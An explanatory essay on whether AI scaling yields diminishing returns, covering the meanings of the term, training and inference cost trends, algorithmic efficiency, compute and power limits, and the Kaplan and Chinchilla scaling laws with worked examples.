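# Does AI scaling show diminishing returns, or do new abilities keep the benefits growing with the cost?

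## The question and the terms it turns on

AI scaling means improving AI models by training them with more computation and data, and usually by making them larger. Since about 2020 it has driven much of the progress in large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. Each step up in scale costs several times as much as the one before, and people disagree about whether the benefits can keep up. Some argue that the benefit per dollar must fall because each further gain takes several times the resources of the last. Others argue that larger models can do things that no number of smaller ones could, so the benefits can grow along with the cost.

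People disagree partly because they use "diminishing returns" for several different claims and measure the returns at different stages between spending and results.

### How a model is trained and measured

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards the outputs that a grader marks as successful. This stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. It also uses compute, and uses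 much more when the model reasons at length before answering.

Developers judge pretraining by loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next word. The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it is 1.39 if the probability is one in four and 0.69 if it is one in two. The model's loss is the average over every token in the test text, also reported as log-perplexity.

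Few customers pay for text prediction itself. Researchers measure a model's abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, such as solving competition math problems or fixing software bugs. They also estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs.

### One set of results, three pictures

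Charts of AI progress often have a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so the gap between 1 and 10 is as wide as the gap between 10 and 100. The choice of axis can determine what a reader concludes before they consider any argument. An invented example has five models, each with ten times the training compute of the one before and able to finish tasks twice as long.

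| Model | Compute (units) | Longest task (hours) | Extra compute per extra hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | |
| B | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| C | 100 | 4 | 45 |
| D | 1,000 | 8 | 225 |
| E | 10,000 | 16 | 1,125 |

On ordinary axes, the first four models are in the left-hand tenth of the chart, where the curve climbs to half its full height. It climbs the other half over the remaining nine-tenths of the width, so it seems to flatten. If only the compute axis is logarithmic, the models are evenly spaced and the curve through their heights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 gets steeper. If both axes are logarithmic, the five points lie on a straight line. All three charts are accurate, and the last column of the table is the same for each of them. An extra hour takes five times as much compute at each step.

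Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives a real example. When OpenAI released its o1 model, it plotted accuracy on competition mathematics against compute on a logarithmic axis and described the improvement as smooth. The straight line on that chart means each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying compute by the same factor.

### Four claims that share a name

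A person who says that scaling shows diminishing returns may mean any of these:

1. *Falling marginal returns.* One more unit of spending adds less benefit than the unit before it. Total benefit may still grow without limit.
2. *Exponential inputs.* Each equal gain requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. With benefit B and compute C, this is B = a + b log C.
3. *A plateau.* Beyond some level, more spending adds nothing.
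4. *A shortfall.* Results come in below what the scaling law predicted for that much compute. (A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to compute, model size or amount of data.)

Exponential inputs imply falling marginal returns, but neither implies a plateau, since a logarithm rises without limit. In the invented models, marginal returns fall at every step, yet there is no plateau. Whether their inputs are exponential depends on how gains are measured. If gains are counted in doublings of task length, each equal gain takes ten times the compute, but if they are counted in hours, compute grows only as about the 3.3rd power of the length. A shortfall can only be judged against a forecast. A line through models A to D predicts 16 hours for model E, so a result of 12 hours would be a shortfall. A result of 20 hours would beat the forecast, but marginal returns would still have fallen,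 because each extra hour would have taken 750 units of compute, against 225 at the previous step.

The difference between these meanings came up in a public exchange in November 2024. Bloomberg had reported that three leading AI companies were seeing diminishing returns from expensive new models, and that an OpenAI model known as Orion had disappointed. The economist Scott Sumner, writing on the economics site Econlib, took the report as support for a doubt he already held. He argued that someone who had absorbed ten good economics textbooks would not even double their knowledge by reading a hundred more. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied under the post that this was true and that the field had always known it: "There has never been a time in AI where the returns did not diminish." Gwern added that developers had measured the decline and used the resulting power laws to design their models,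 and that only a shortfall, a sign that something had gone wrong beyond the predicted decline, would be news.

A disappointing model does not by itself show that the scaling laws have failed. Gwern estimates that the leaps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took roughly a hundredfold increase in compute. A successor with only a tenfold increase should therefore seem underwhelming even if every scaling law held exactly.

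OpenAI has since published the pretraining loss of its models from GPT-3.5 onwards, measured on text held back from training (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for the evaluation group METR that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, some seven times faster. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts. If the figures are sound, pretraining had not reached a plateau.

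It is harder to say whether the flat years were a shortfall, because the chart plots results by date and doesn't show compute, which Raschka regrets. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers a mundane default explanation, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If that is right, the flat stretch came mostly from a lack of scaling and is not evidence that a scaling law broke.

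### Three links between money and value

More spending lowers a model's loss, lower loss brings more ability, and that ability has value to the people who use it. Each of these relationships has its own curve, so diminishing returns in one can disappear or get worse in the next.

Suppose each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by the same small amount, and each such reduction doubles the length of task a model can finish. If doubling the task length also doubles the model's value, value per unit of compute falls to a fifth of its previous level with each tenfold increase. If doubling the task length multiplies the model's value by ten, value per unit of compute stays level, and if it multiplies the value by more than ten, value per unit of compute rises. Loss falls with compute in the same way in all three cases, so data about loss can't be used to distinguish them.

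Gwern's reply to Sumner lists things that might have gone wrong with the models of 2024, and they can be sorted by the same links. The models might have been predicting text less well than expected. They might have been predicting it as well as expected while their benchmark scores failed to improve. Or the scores might have risen while users were unimpressed. Gwern argued that these failures have different causes and implications, and that no one could tell from second-hand press reports which had occurred.

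OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not reflect that stage. Spending on reinforcement learning or longer inference can therefore raise ability without lowering pretraining loss.

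In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much models improve without a fall in loss. He scored open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Among models with equal loss, scores rose over time about 52% as fast as they did among the most capable open-weight models at each date (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, roughly half of the recent pace of improvement would have continued even if loss had stopped falling.

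Loss can also fall smoothly while new abilities appear abruptly. GPT-3 was 117 times the size of GPT-2, and its loss was close to the value expected from the power law. Yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, a benefit that Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), called "qualitatively distinct" from knowing more facts. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked of OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. People who expect new abilities from the next model can cite this history, but neither they nor sceptics can use the loss curve to predict the next ability or rule it out.

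The link between ability and value is the least settled part of the accounting. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, covers a Stanford study which concludes that scaling is hitting limits and that AI "is not yet paying its way". The first finding concerns what more scale adds, while the second concerns whether total benefits so far exceed total costs. The second doesn't establish diminishing returns, which would mean that each further increase in spending yields less than the last. An industry can lose money overall while each generation of its product earns more per dollar than the last, or be very profitable while its returns decline.

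### The two arguments

With these distinctions in hand, the case that benefits keep pace with cost can be written as an argument with three premises.

1. Each step in scale multiplies the cost.
2. Each step brings qualitatively new abilities, meaning abilities that no number of copies of an earlier model, and no extra running time, can replace.
3. The value of these abilities grows at least as fast as the cost.

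Therefore benefit per dollar does not flatten.

The arithmetic is sound. If a step multiplies cost by m and value by at least m, the ratio of value to cost cannot fall, and the value added per dollar added is at least as high as the ratio before the step. This uses only the premises about cost and value; the premise about new abilities is meant to make the premise about value believable. If a thousand copies of the old model could do the new model's work, no sensible customer would pay more for the new model than the thousand copies cost, and that price would cap its value. A qualitatively new ability removes the cap, but it does not show that the value is high, since an ability can be entirely new and worth very little.

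"Qualitatively new" is also a stricter condition than "emergent", the usual term for an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack. A smaller model that fails on one attempt might succeed at least once in a thousand, and then the larger model's ability would be emergent but replaceable by repeated attempts with the smaller model.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to this argument in *Three Observations* (2025). He accepts the sceptics' point that inputs must grow exponentially, writing that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. But he also writes that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", and so he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. Exponential value might not be enough, because value that doubles with every tenfold increase in resources is exponential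 in intelligence but still grows more slowly than cost. For value to catch up, the multiplier has to grow. If successive steps multiplied value by 2, 4, 8 and 16, the fourth would be the first to exceed the tenfold rise in cost. Altman gives figures for his observation about falling prices, but none for the one about value.

The opposing argument starts from the same place.

1. Each step in scale multiplies the cost.
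2. Each step adds about as much ability as the step before, and where the new model seems to do something new, an older one with more attempts, more time or better tools can largely match it.
3. The value of the added ability grows more slowly than the cost, because people put AI to its most valuable uses first and because other bottlenecks limit what further ability is worth.

Therefore benefit per dollar falls with each step, and if the gap persists, some step will cost more than it returns.

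Ben West set out a simple version of the premise about value in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, which Tremlett and Ord (2026) opened on an online forum. If human labour has a constant hourly wage, a model that can do a task twice as long is exactly twice as valuable, which cannot offset a cost that more than doubles. West thought this an implausible simplification. A client who needs a sixteen-hour job done, for example, may have no use for two halves of it. For the invented models, though, value would have to grow as about the 3.3rd power of task length, rather than in proportion to it, to keep up with compute.

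Both arguments start from the premise that cost multiplies at every step, so evidence for that premise favours neither. Ord, whose reading of the scaling laws is about as pessimistic as any, makes the same point in his essay. He writes that measures of AI quality scale very poorly with resources, while real-world effects may scale much better. He adds that if financial returns grew proportionally faster than resources, marginal returns would be increasing.

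The shared premise describes only what a larger model costs with the methods of a given date. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods or data that reach the same result with less compute, lowers that cost from year to year. A chart of successive models therefore combines the effects of higher spending and better methods. Even if it shows ability per dollar rising steadily over five years, it doesn't show what ten times the money would have bought in any one of those years.

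Another sceptical argument does not depend on value. Ord says in the forum thread that he is neutral on whether the pretraining laws will keep holding, but he expects appreciable slowing from 2027 because gains that need exponentially growing inputs cannot continue forever. Even if every generation of models earned back many times what it cost, developers could still run short of chips, electric power or good text. Ord accepts that new ways of using compute may keep arriving as the old ones run out, so that the long-run trend is a stack of S-shaped curves, as it was for computer chips.

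## What a more capable model costs, and why a given ability gets cheaper

The cost of training a leading AI model has multiplied year after year. People often treat this record as proof of the premise that both arguments share, that cost grows exponentially with ability. It isn't proof, because cost can grow exponentially over time without growing exponentially with ability.

Suppose two companies each double their training budget every year, from $1 million to $16 million over four years. The first company's five models can finish tasks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 hours, and the second company's can finish tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. A chart of cost against date shows the same exponential curve for both. But the first company pays an extra $1 million for its second hour and an extra $8 million for its fifth, while the second company pays $1 million for every hour, so only the first company's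 costs rise exponentially with ability.

Budgets can also grow for reasons largely unrelated to what a better model requires, such as investors' growing confidence. The same growth in budgets can accompany very different rates of improvement. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length.

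### What training runs have cost

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated the cost of training 41 models from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Chips outlast a training run, so for each run they counted only the value the chips lost during it, plus electricity. They assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value a year as better chips appear, so a three-month run on new chips costs roughly 8% of their purchase price, before electricity.

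By this measure, the cost of a frontier training run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval: 2.0 to 2.9). Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high but grew at almost the same rate, 2.5-fold a year.

The most expensive publicly announced model that Cottier and colleagues found was GPT-4, which cost $40 million to train. Its hardware cost about $800 million to buy, and the owner of the chips has to pay that before training starts. For GPT-4 and three other models, they also counted experiments, failed attempts and the pay of research staff. With equity included, staff made up 29% to 49% of the total, computing hardware 47% to 64%, and energy only 2% to 6%. If the trend continued, a training run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had expected runs at close to that price as early as 2024.

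Epoch AI's more recent estimate is higher, with training costs growing 3.5-fold a year. Compute has grown fivefold a year, and cheaper chips explain most of the difference. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, and 3.5 times 1.49 is 5.2. So most of the additional compute has come from additional spending.

Developers usually keep their training compute secret, so such trends depend on outsiders' estimates. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, provided a rare check on those estimates when he disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning and quotes Anthropic's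 remark that many models used "considerably less". Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He added that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so estimates for other companies may be less inflated.

In a comment under backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov lowered his estimate of the compute used to train Anthropic's Opus 4 models. He had guessed that Anthropic first trained them with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, using the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips and an 8-bit number format, in which these chips work about twice as fast as in the older 16-bit format. He now guesses 16-bit training on the equivalent of 25,000 chips. Each change halves the estimate, so together they cut it to a quarter. Nesov also points out that Anthropic's largest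 models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations, since the disclosure is only about "most" models. The disclosure therefore lowers the estimates for particular models but doesn't establish how fast compute has grown.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit format. If training uses 40% of that capacity and an hour on the chip costs $2, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs roughly $140 million. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A $140 million run would be about 1.4% of that quarter's bill.

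Much of the rest goes on running models for customers and on research, which is part of the cost of a better model. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which the pace of software progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling research compute alone then raises the pace by about 37%, while doubling both labor and compute doubles the pace. A developer can therefore make its final training run cheap by spending heavily on earlier experiments, so adding up only the final runs understates the cost of progress.

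### Moving along the cost curve and shifting it

For any given date, one could plot a curve of what each level of ability would cost with the methods and chips then available. A developer that spends more moves along the curve to a higher ability. Better methods and cheaper chips shift the whole curve, so every level of ability costs less. The shared premise is about the shape of the curve at one date, but the yearly record combines both kinds of movement.

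Effective compute measures the combined effect of more compute and better algorithms. It is the compute a developer uses, multiplied by how many times more each operation achieves than it would have with the methods of a chosen base year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. If compute also rises fivefold a year, effective compute rises about thirtyfold.

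In that case, a developer still using last year's methods would need thirty times last year's compute to match this year's best model, but the record shows only a fivefold increase. The record therefore understates how steeply cost rises with ability at any one date. It is better evidence for the premise than it first appears, but only when combined with an estimate of how much methods have improved. If ability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, better methods account for 53% of the year's gain (log 6 divided by log 30) and more compute for the other 47%.

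Nesov's comments include a conjectural example of the same distinction. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and methods available later in 2026 make training about three times as efficient, the curve would shift so that a new model of the same ability would need only about 10²⁶ operations. A model as good as the later Fable 5.2 would need more than that even with the new methods, because the developer would also have to move along the curve.

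Kaplan's disclosure could change estimates of how much of the gains came from better methods and how much from more compute. Researchers often estimate efficiency by comparing models' abilities with their compute, and they attribute any gains beyond those expected from compute to better methods. If outsiders have overestimated the compute of recent models by more than they did for earlier ones, they have attributed some gains to compute that came from methods. If they overestimated by the same factor every year, the estimated growth rates would stay the same.

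### How much the methods have improved

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the shift for pretraining by training old and new kinds of model side by side. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained models using recipes from one year and text from another.

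The models were trained on different text, so they could not be compared fairly by their loss on one fixed text. They were compared instead by their scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. At a compute budget of 10¹⁹ operations, six years of improvements in data raised scores as much as a 12.0-fold increase in compute would have, and six years of improvements in model recipes raised them as much as a 3.7-fold increase.

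The 2019 collection held only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later collections were far larger and were filtered with more sophisticated tools, such as classifiers trained to predict which text would most improve a model.

The data and model gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a reasonable estimate of the total, about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is far below sixfold a year, which would compound to almost 47,000-fold over the same period.

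Some of the gap comes from what Patel and Han left out. They tested only published pretraining methods, so they missed leading companies' private methods and the gains from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital gives the example of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index despite nearly identical pretraining loss. Some of that improvement came from the compute used for reinforcement learning rather than from better methods.

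Patel and Han's experiment was also very small, with a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-millionth of 10²⁶. They give reasons why both of their figures might be misleading at full size. The experiment may overstate the value of better data, because small models have little capacity and so benefit a great deal from carefully chosen text. Large models may do better with more text of lower average quality, because strict filtering leaves so little that they have to train on the same passages many times. The experiment may understate the value of better recipes, because much of that work has prevented large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and a small run would not have had these problems.

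*Is There "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), by Matthias Mertens and colleagues at MIT, compared 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 to estimate how benchmark performance depended on training compute, release date and developer. At the frontier, differences in compute explained 80% to 90% of the differences in performance. Below the frontier, progress shared across developers and each developer's own techniques greatly reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Some developers trained two models whose compute efficiency differed more than 40-fold.

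This seems to conflict with Anthropic's account, in which methods have contributed much of the recent progress. Part of the reason may be that methods adopted by every leading company can improve all the leading models while explaining few of the differences between them. Also, if outsiders overestimate compute most for the most capable models, an analysis based on their figures will give compute too much credit. Neither explanation makes compute unimportant, and IT之家 reports McCandlish as saying that it remains an important foundation for AI research.

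### Some methods pay off only at scale

Many better methods help more at some scales than at others, but dividing progress into scale and methods assumes that they help equally at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the example of mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. In his invented figures, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵.

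Davidson then imagines a company that trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, using better methods. The 2025 methods would need 10²⁶ operations to match the second model. Effective compute has therefore risen tenfold, and there are two reasonable ways to divide the increase.

One way to divide the tenfold gain is to compare the methods at the larger scale. The old methods need 10²⁶ operations where the new ones need 3 × 10²⁵, so methods contributed a factor of 3.3 and compute a factor of 3. The other way is to compare them at the smaller scale. Suppose the new methods with 10²⁵ operations match the old ones with 2.5 × 10²⁵. Methods then contributed a factor of 2.5, which leaves a factor of 4 for compute, even though the company used only three times as much. Both divisions are valid, and each multiplies out to ten.

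If the company went ten years without updating its comparison, the two answers could differ greatly. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much, so he expects the difference to be small in practice. He asks companies to publish the data that would show how large it is.

So part of the shift in the curve depends on continued spending. A developer that froze its training budget could still find better methods, but it would gain little from those that need larger runs. A new method can also make further scaling more productive than it was under the old one. A forecast based on steady gains from new methods, regardless of scale, would therefore be too optimistic about a company that stops scaling, while one based only on old methods would be too pessimistic about a company that continues.

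### The price of running a model falls and rises

Customers pay to run models, so the prices they face show the same two movements. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. The price of a fixed score fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

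One example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could reach that score for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for about 0.04 cents a question.

Prices fall fastest when an ability is new, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up. If so, some of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins, and the underlying cost drops more slowly than the price.

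In *The Price of Progress* (2026), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token. Counting all the tokens matters because a reasoning model with a low price per token can still be expensive per answer if it generates many more tokens. In their data, from April 2024 to November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

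The researchers looked separately at open-weight models to remove the effect of profit margins. Any hosting company can offer these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware. After the researchers also divided out the falling price of chips, the remaining decline was about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

But Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price of running frontier models was rising between 3- and 18-fold a year. Newer models were often larger and reasoned for longer, which more than offset the falling price of each token. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a high-effort version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles.

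In a hypothetical three-year example, the best model in year 0 costs $1 per task. Each year, the cost of running the newest model triples, which is the low end of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found, and the price of each existing level of ability falls by a factor of 13.

| Level of ability | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of year 0 | $1.00 | $0.077 | $0.0059 | $0.00046 |
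| Best of year 1 | | $3.00 | $0.23 | $0.018 |
| Best of year 2 | | | $9.00 | $0.69 |
| Best of year 3 | | | | $27.00 |

Each row shows an ability getting cheaper, while the diagonal from $1 to $27 shows the frontier getting more expensive. The last column shows what a customer pays for each level in year 3. Each level there costs 39 times as much as the one below it, because it started at three times the price and has had one less year of 13-fold price decline. The diagonal rises only threefold per level, so it greatly understates how steeply the price rises with ability at any one date.

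In practice, new abilities lose their price premium fastest, so the gap between the newest model and its predecessor would tend to be wider than 39-fold, and the gaps between older models would be narrower.

In the table, a customer who never spends more than $1 per task can buy year 2's best ability in year 3 and have 31 cents left. If each new level counts as an equal gain, a fixed budget gives roughly 70% of the progress at the frontier (log 13 divided by log 39).

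Gundlach and colleagues measured something similar with real models. Scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast when the cost of running the benchmark was held fixed as when it could rise. Rising costs explained much less of the progress on a mathematics test and a software engineering test. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have helped more on those two tests, since it can improve a model without making it more expensive to run.

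These prices cover only the model's own work. Mira, a commenter on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that real work also involves retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and expected the price of a completed job to fall much more slowly. Another commenter, Nils Lehr, argued that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so prices may have fallen faster than costs. The comparison with open-weight models only partly addresses this argument, because it limits the profit margin on running a model, but the price need not include the cost of training one.

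Falling prices also limit how long a developer can make money from an old model. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. A company that stops improving its models therefore soon has to compete with open models that its customers can run on their own computers.

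### How long spending can keep multiplying

No budget can grow 3.5-fold a year for long. If the most expensive training run costs $1 billion at the start of 2027, then at that rate the most expensive run would cost $43 billion by the start of 2030 and $1.8 trillion by the start of 2033. However, *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate constraint on the growth of frontier compute. Later funding will depend on whether revenue grows with spending.

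The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the computing power used for frontier training runs has grown. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, half the rate for frontier training compute. If both trends continued, the share of new computing power needed for the largest run would double every year. Starting from 1% today, that share would reach 100% in less than seven years. Long before then, training would compete for chips with research and paying customers. Better chip designs can ease the pressure from customer demand. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

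Power and construction time limit how quickly a developer can start using new chips. The largest AI data centers are approaching a gigawatt of capacity, enough for roughly a million American homes, and a site of that size takes about two years to build. A developer therefore has to commit to the computing power for a future model long before it knows how good the current one will be.

The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, which means the largest site's capacity would slightly more than double each year. If no larger site appears by then, developers could increase training compute fivefold a year only by training for longer, using their chips more efficiently or spreading a run across several sites. Epoch AI nevertheless expects the trends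 behind the growth in training compute to continue through 2030.

Data is the hardest limit to assess. In Patel and Han's experiment, most of the efficiency gains came from larger and better collections of text, but the internet is not producing new text on the scale of what it already holds, and developers can filter a fixed supply only so many times. The leading companies also train on synthetic data, which is text generated by AI models. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data can extend the supply without making models worse. They have no particular reason to think it will fail, but if it does, the main source of the gains they measured would run out. However, choosing training data is largely a matter of trying options and measuring the results, and Patel and Han cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could do much of that work.

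## How loss falls as compute grows

The strongest technical case for diminishing returns comes from experiments, because experimenters can hold the training method fixed and vary only the scale. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues (2020) reported the best-known set in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which they wrote at OpenAI before several of them left to found Anthropic. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns during training. When they matched the size of the model to the available compute and had plenty of text, loss followed a power law:

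L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

L is loss, C is compute and C₀ is a constant. Multiplying compute by m therefore multiplies loss by m^(−0.050). Doubling compute lowers loss by 3.4%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 11%.

In his January 2025 essay, Ord calculated how much compute it takes to halve the loss. Multiplying compute by m divides the loss by m^0.050, so halving the loss requires m to be 2^(1/0.050), which is 2^20, or about a million. A chart in the 2020 paper shows loss falling from 6 to 3 as compute rises by that factor. The chart doesn't look discouraging, because both axes are logarithmic and, as Ord points out, automatic clipping and rescaling make the line run from corner to corner.

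Ord also rearranged the formula to show that the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, if accuracy is defined as the reciprocal of loss. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the computation it needs grows as a fixed power of its size, but in practice that power is rarely above 3. Ord thinks better training methods don't solve this problem, because they change the formula's constant but not its exponent. A method that makes training three times as efficient gives a one-time reduction in loss of about 5%. Methods that help more at larger scales, like those in Davidson's example, would be an exception, because they make loss fall faster as compute grows.

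A small drop in loss can correspond to a large improvement for users. According to Ord, GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Under the same power law, each of these increases lowers loss by only 19%, but few people who used the models would have called the difference that small.

### A floor under the loss

Under the 2020 formula, loss would fall to zero if compute grew without limit, but real text is too unpredictable for that. After the words "I really like", a writer might put "chocolate", "music" or any of a thousand other words, and no amount of training would let a model always predict which one. Kaplan and colleagues knew this and expected their trend to level off eventually.

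Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built the floor into their formula. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted this equation to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A/N^a is the loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss from its limited training text. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain for an infinitely large model trained on infinite text. People call the formula the Chinchilla law, after a model the team trained to test its conclusions. The published fit has E = 1.69, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

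The equation gives loss in terms of size and text. Turning it into a law about compute takes four steps.

1. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so C is roughly 6ND. With a fixed budget, making the model 1% larger means training it on about 1% less text.
2. Making the model 1% larger cuts the size term by about a%, while the loss of text raises the other term by about b%. The budget is best divided when these effects cancel, which happens when a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.
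3. This balance has to hold at every budget, so the two terms shrink in step. Combined with C = 6ND, it makes the best model size grow as C^(b/(a+b)) and the best amount of text grow as C^(a/(a+b)).
4. Putting either result back into its own term gives the same power of compute, so the whole reducible part of the loss, L − E, is proportional to C^(−ab/(a+b)).

With the published values, ab/(a+b) is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Halving the reducible loss then takes roughly 90 times the compute (2^(1/0.154)).

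In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues checked the fit by recovering the data points from a figure in the DeepMind paper and fitting the equation again. The DeepMind team had reported confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, but the team had probably made fewer than 500. The corrected fit has E = 1.82, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. These values raise the compute exponent to about 0.178, so halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute.

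### A million times or fifty times

A sceptic can therefore say that halving the loss takes a million times the compute, while an optimist can say 50 to 90 times, because they are halving different quantities. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and the corrected fit puts its loss at 1.97, of which 1.82 is irreducible. The table shows the loss the same formula predicts for larger training runs, with compute given as a multiple of Chinchilla's.

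| Compute (units) | Total loss | Reducible loss | Fall in loss per extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.974 | 0.157 | |
| 10 | 1.921 | 0.104 | 0.0059 |
| 100 | 1.886 | 0.069 | 0.00039 |
| 1,000 | 1.863 | 0.046 | 0.000026 |

Under the Chinchilla law, a thousandfold increase in compute lowers the total loss by less than 6% and the reducible loss by 71%. Halving the total loss is impossible, because half of 1.97 is far below the floor. The Chinchilla law therefore predicts a smaller drop in total loss than the 2020 law does, but a larger drop in the part that training can remove.

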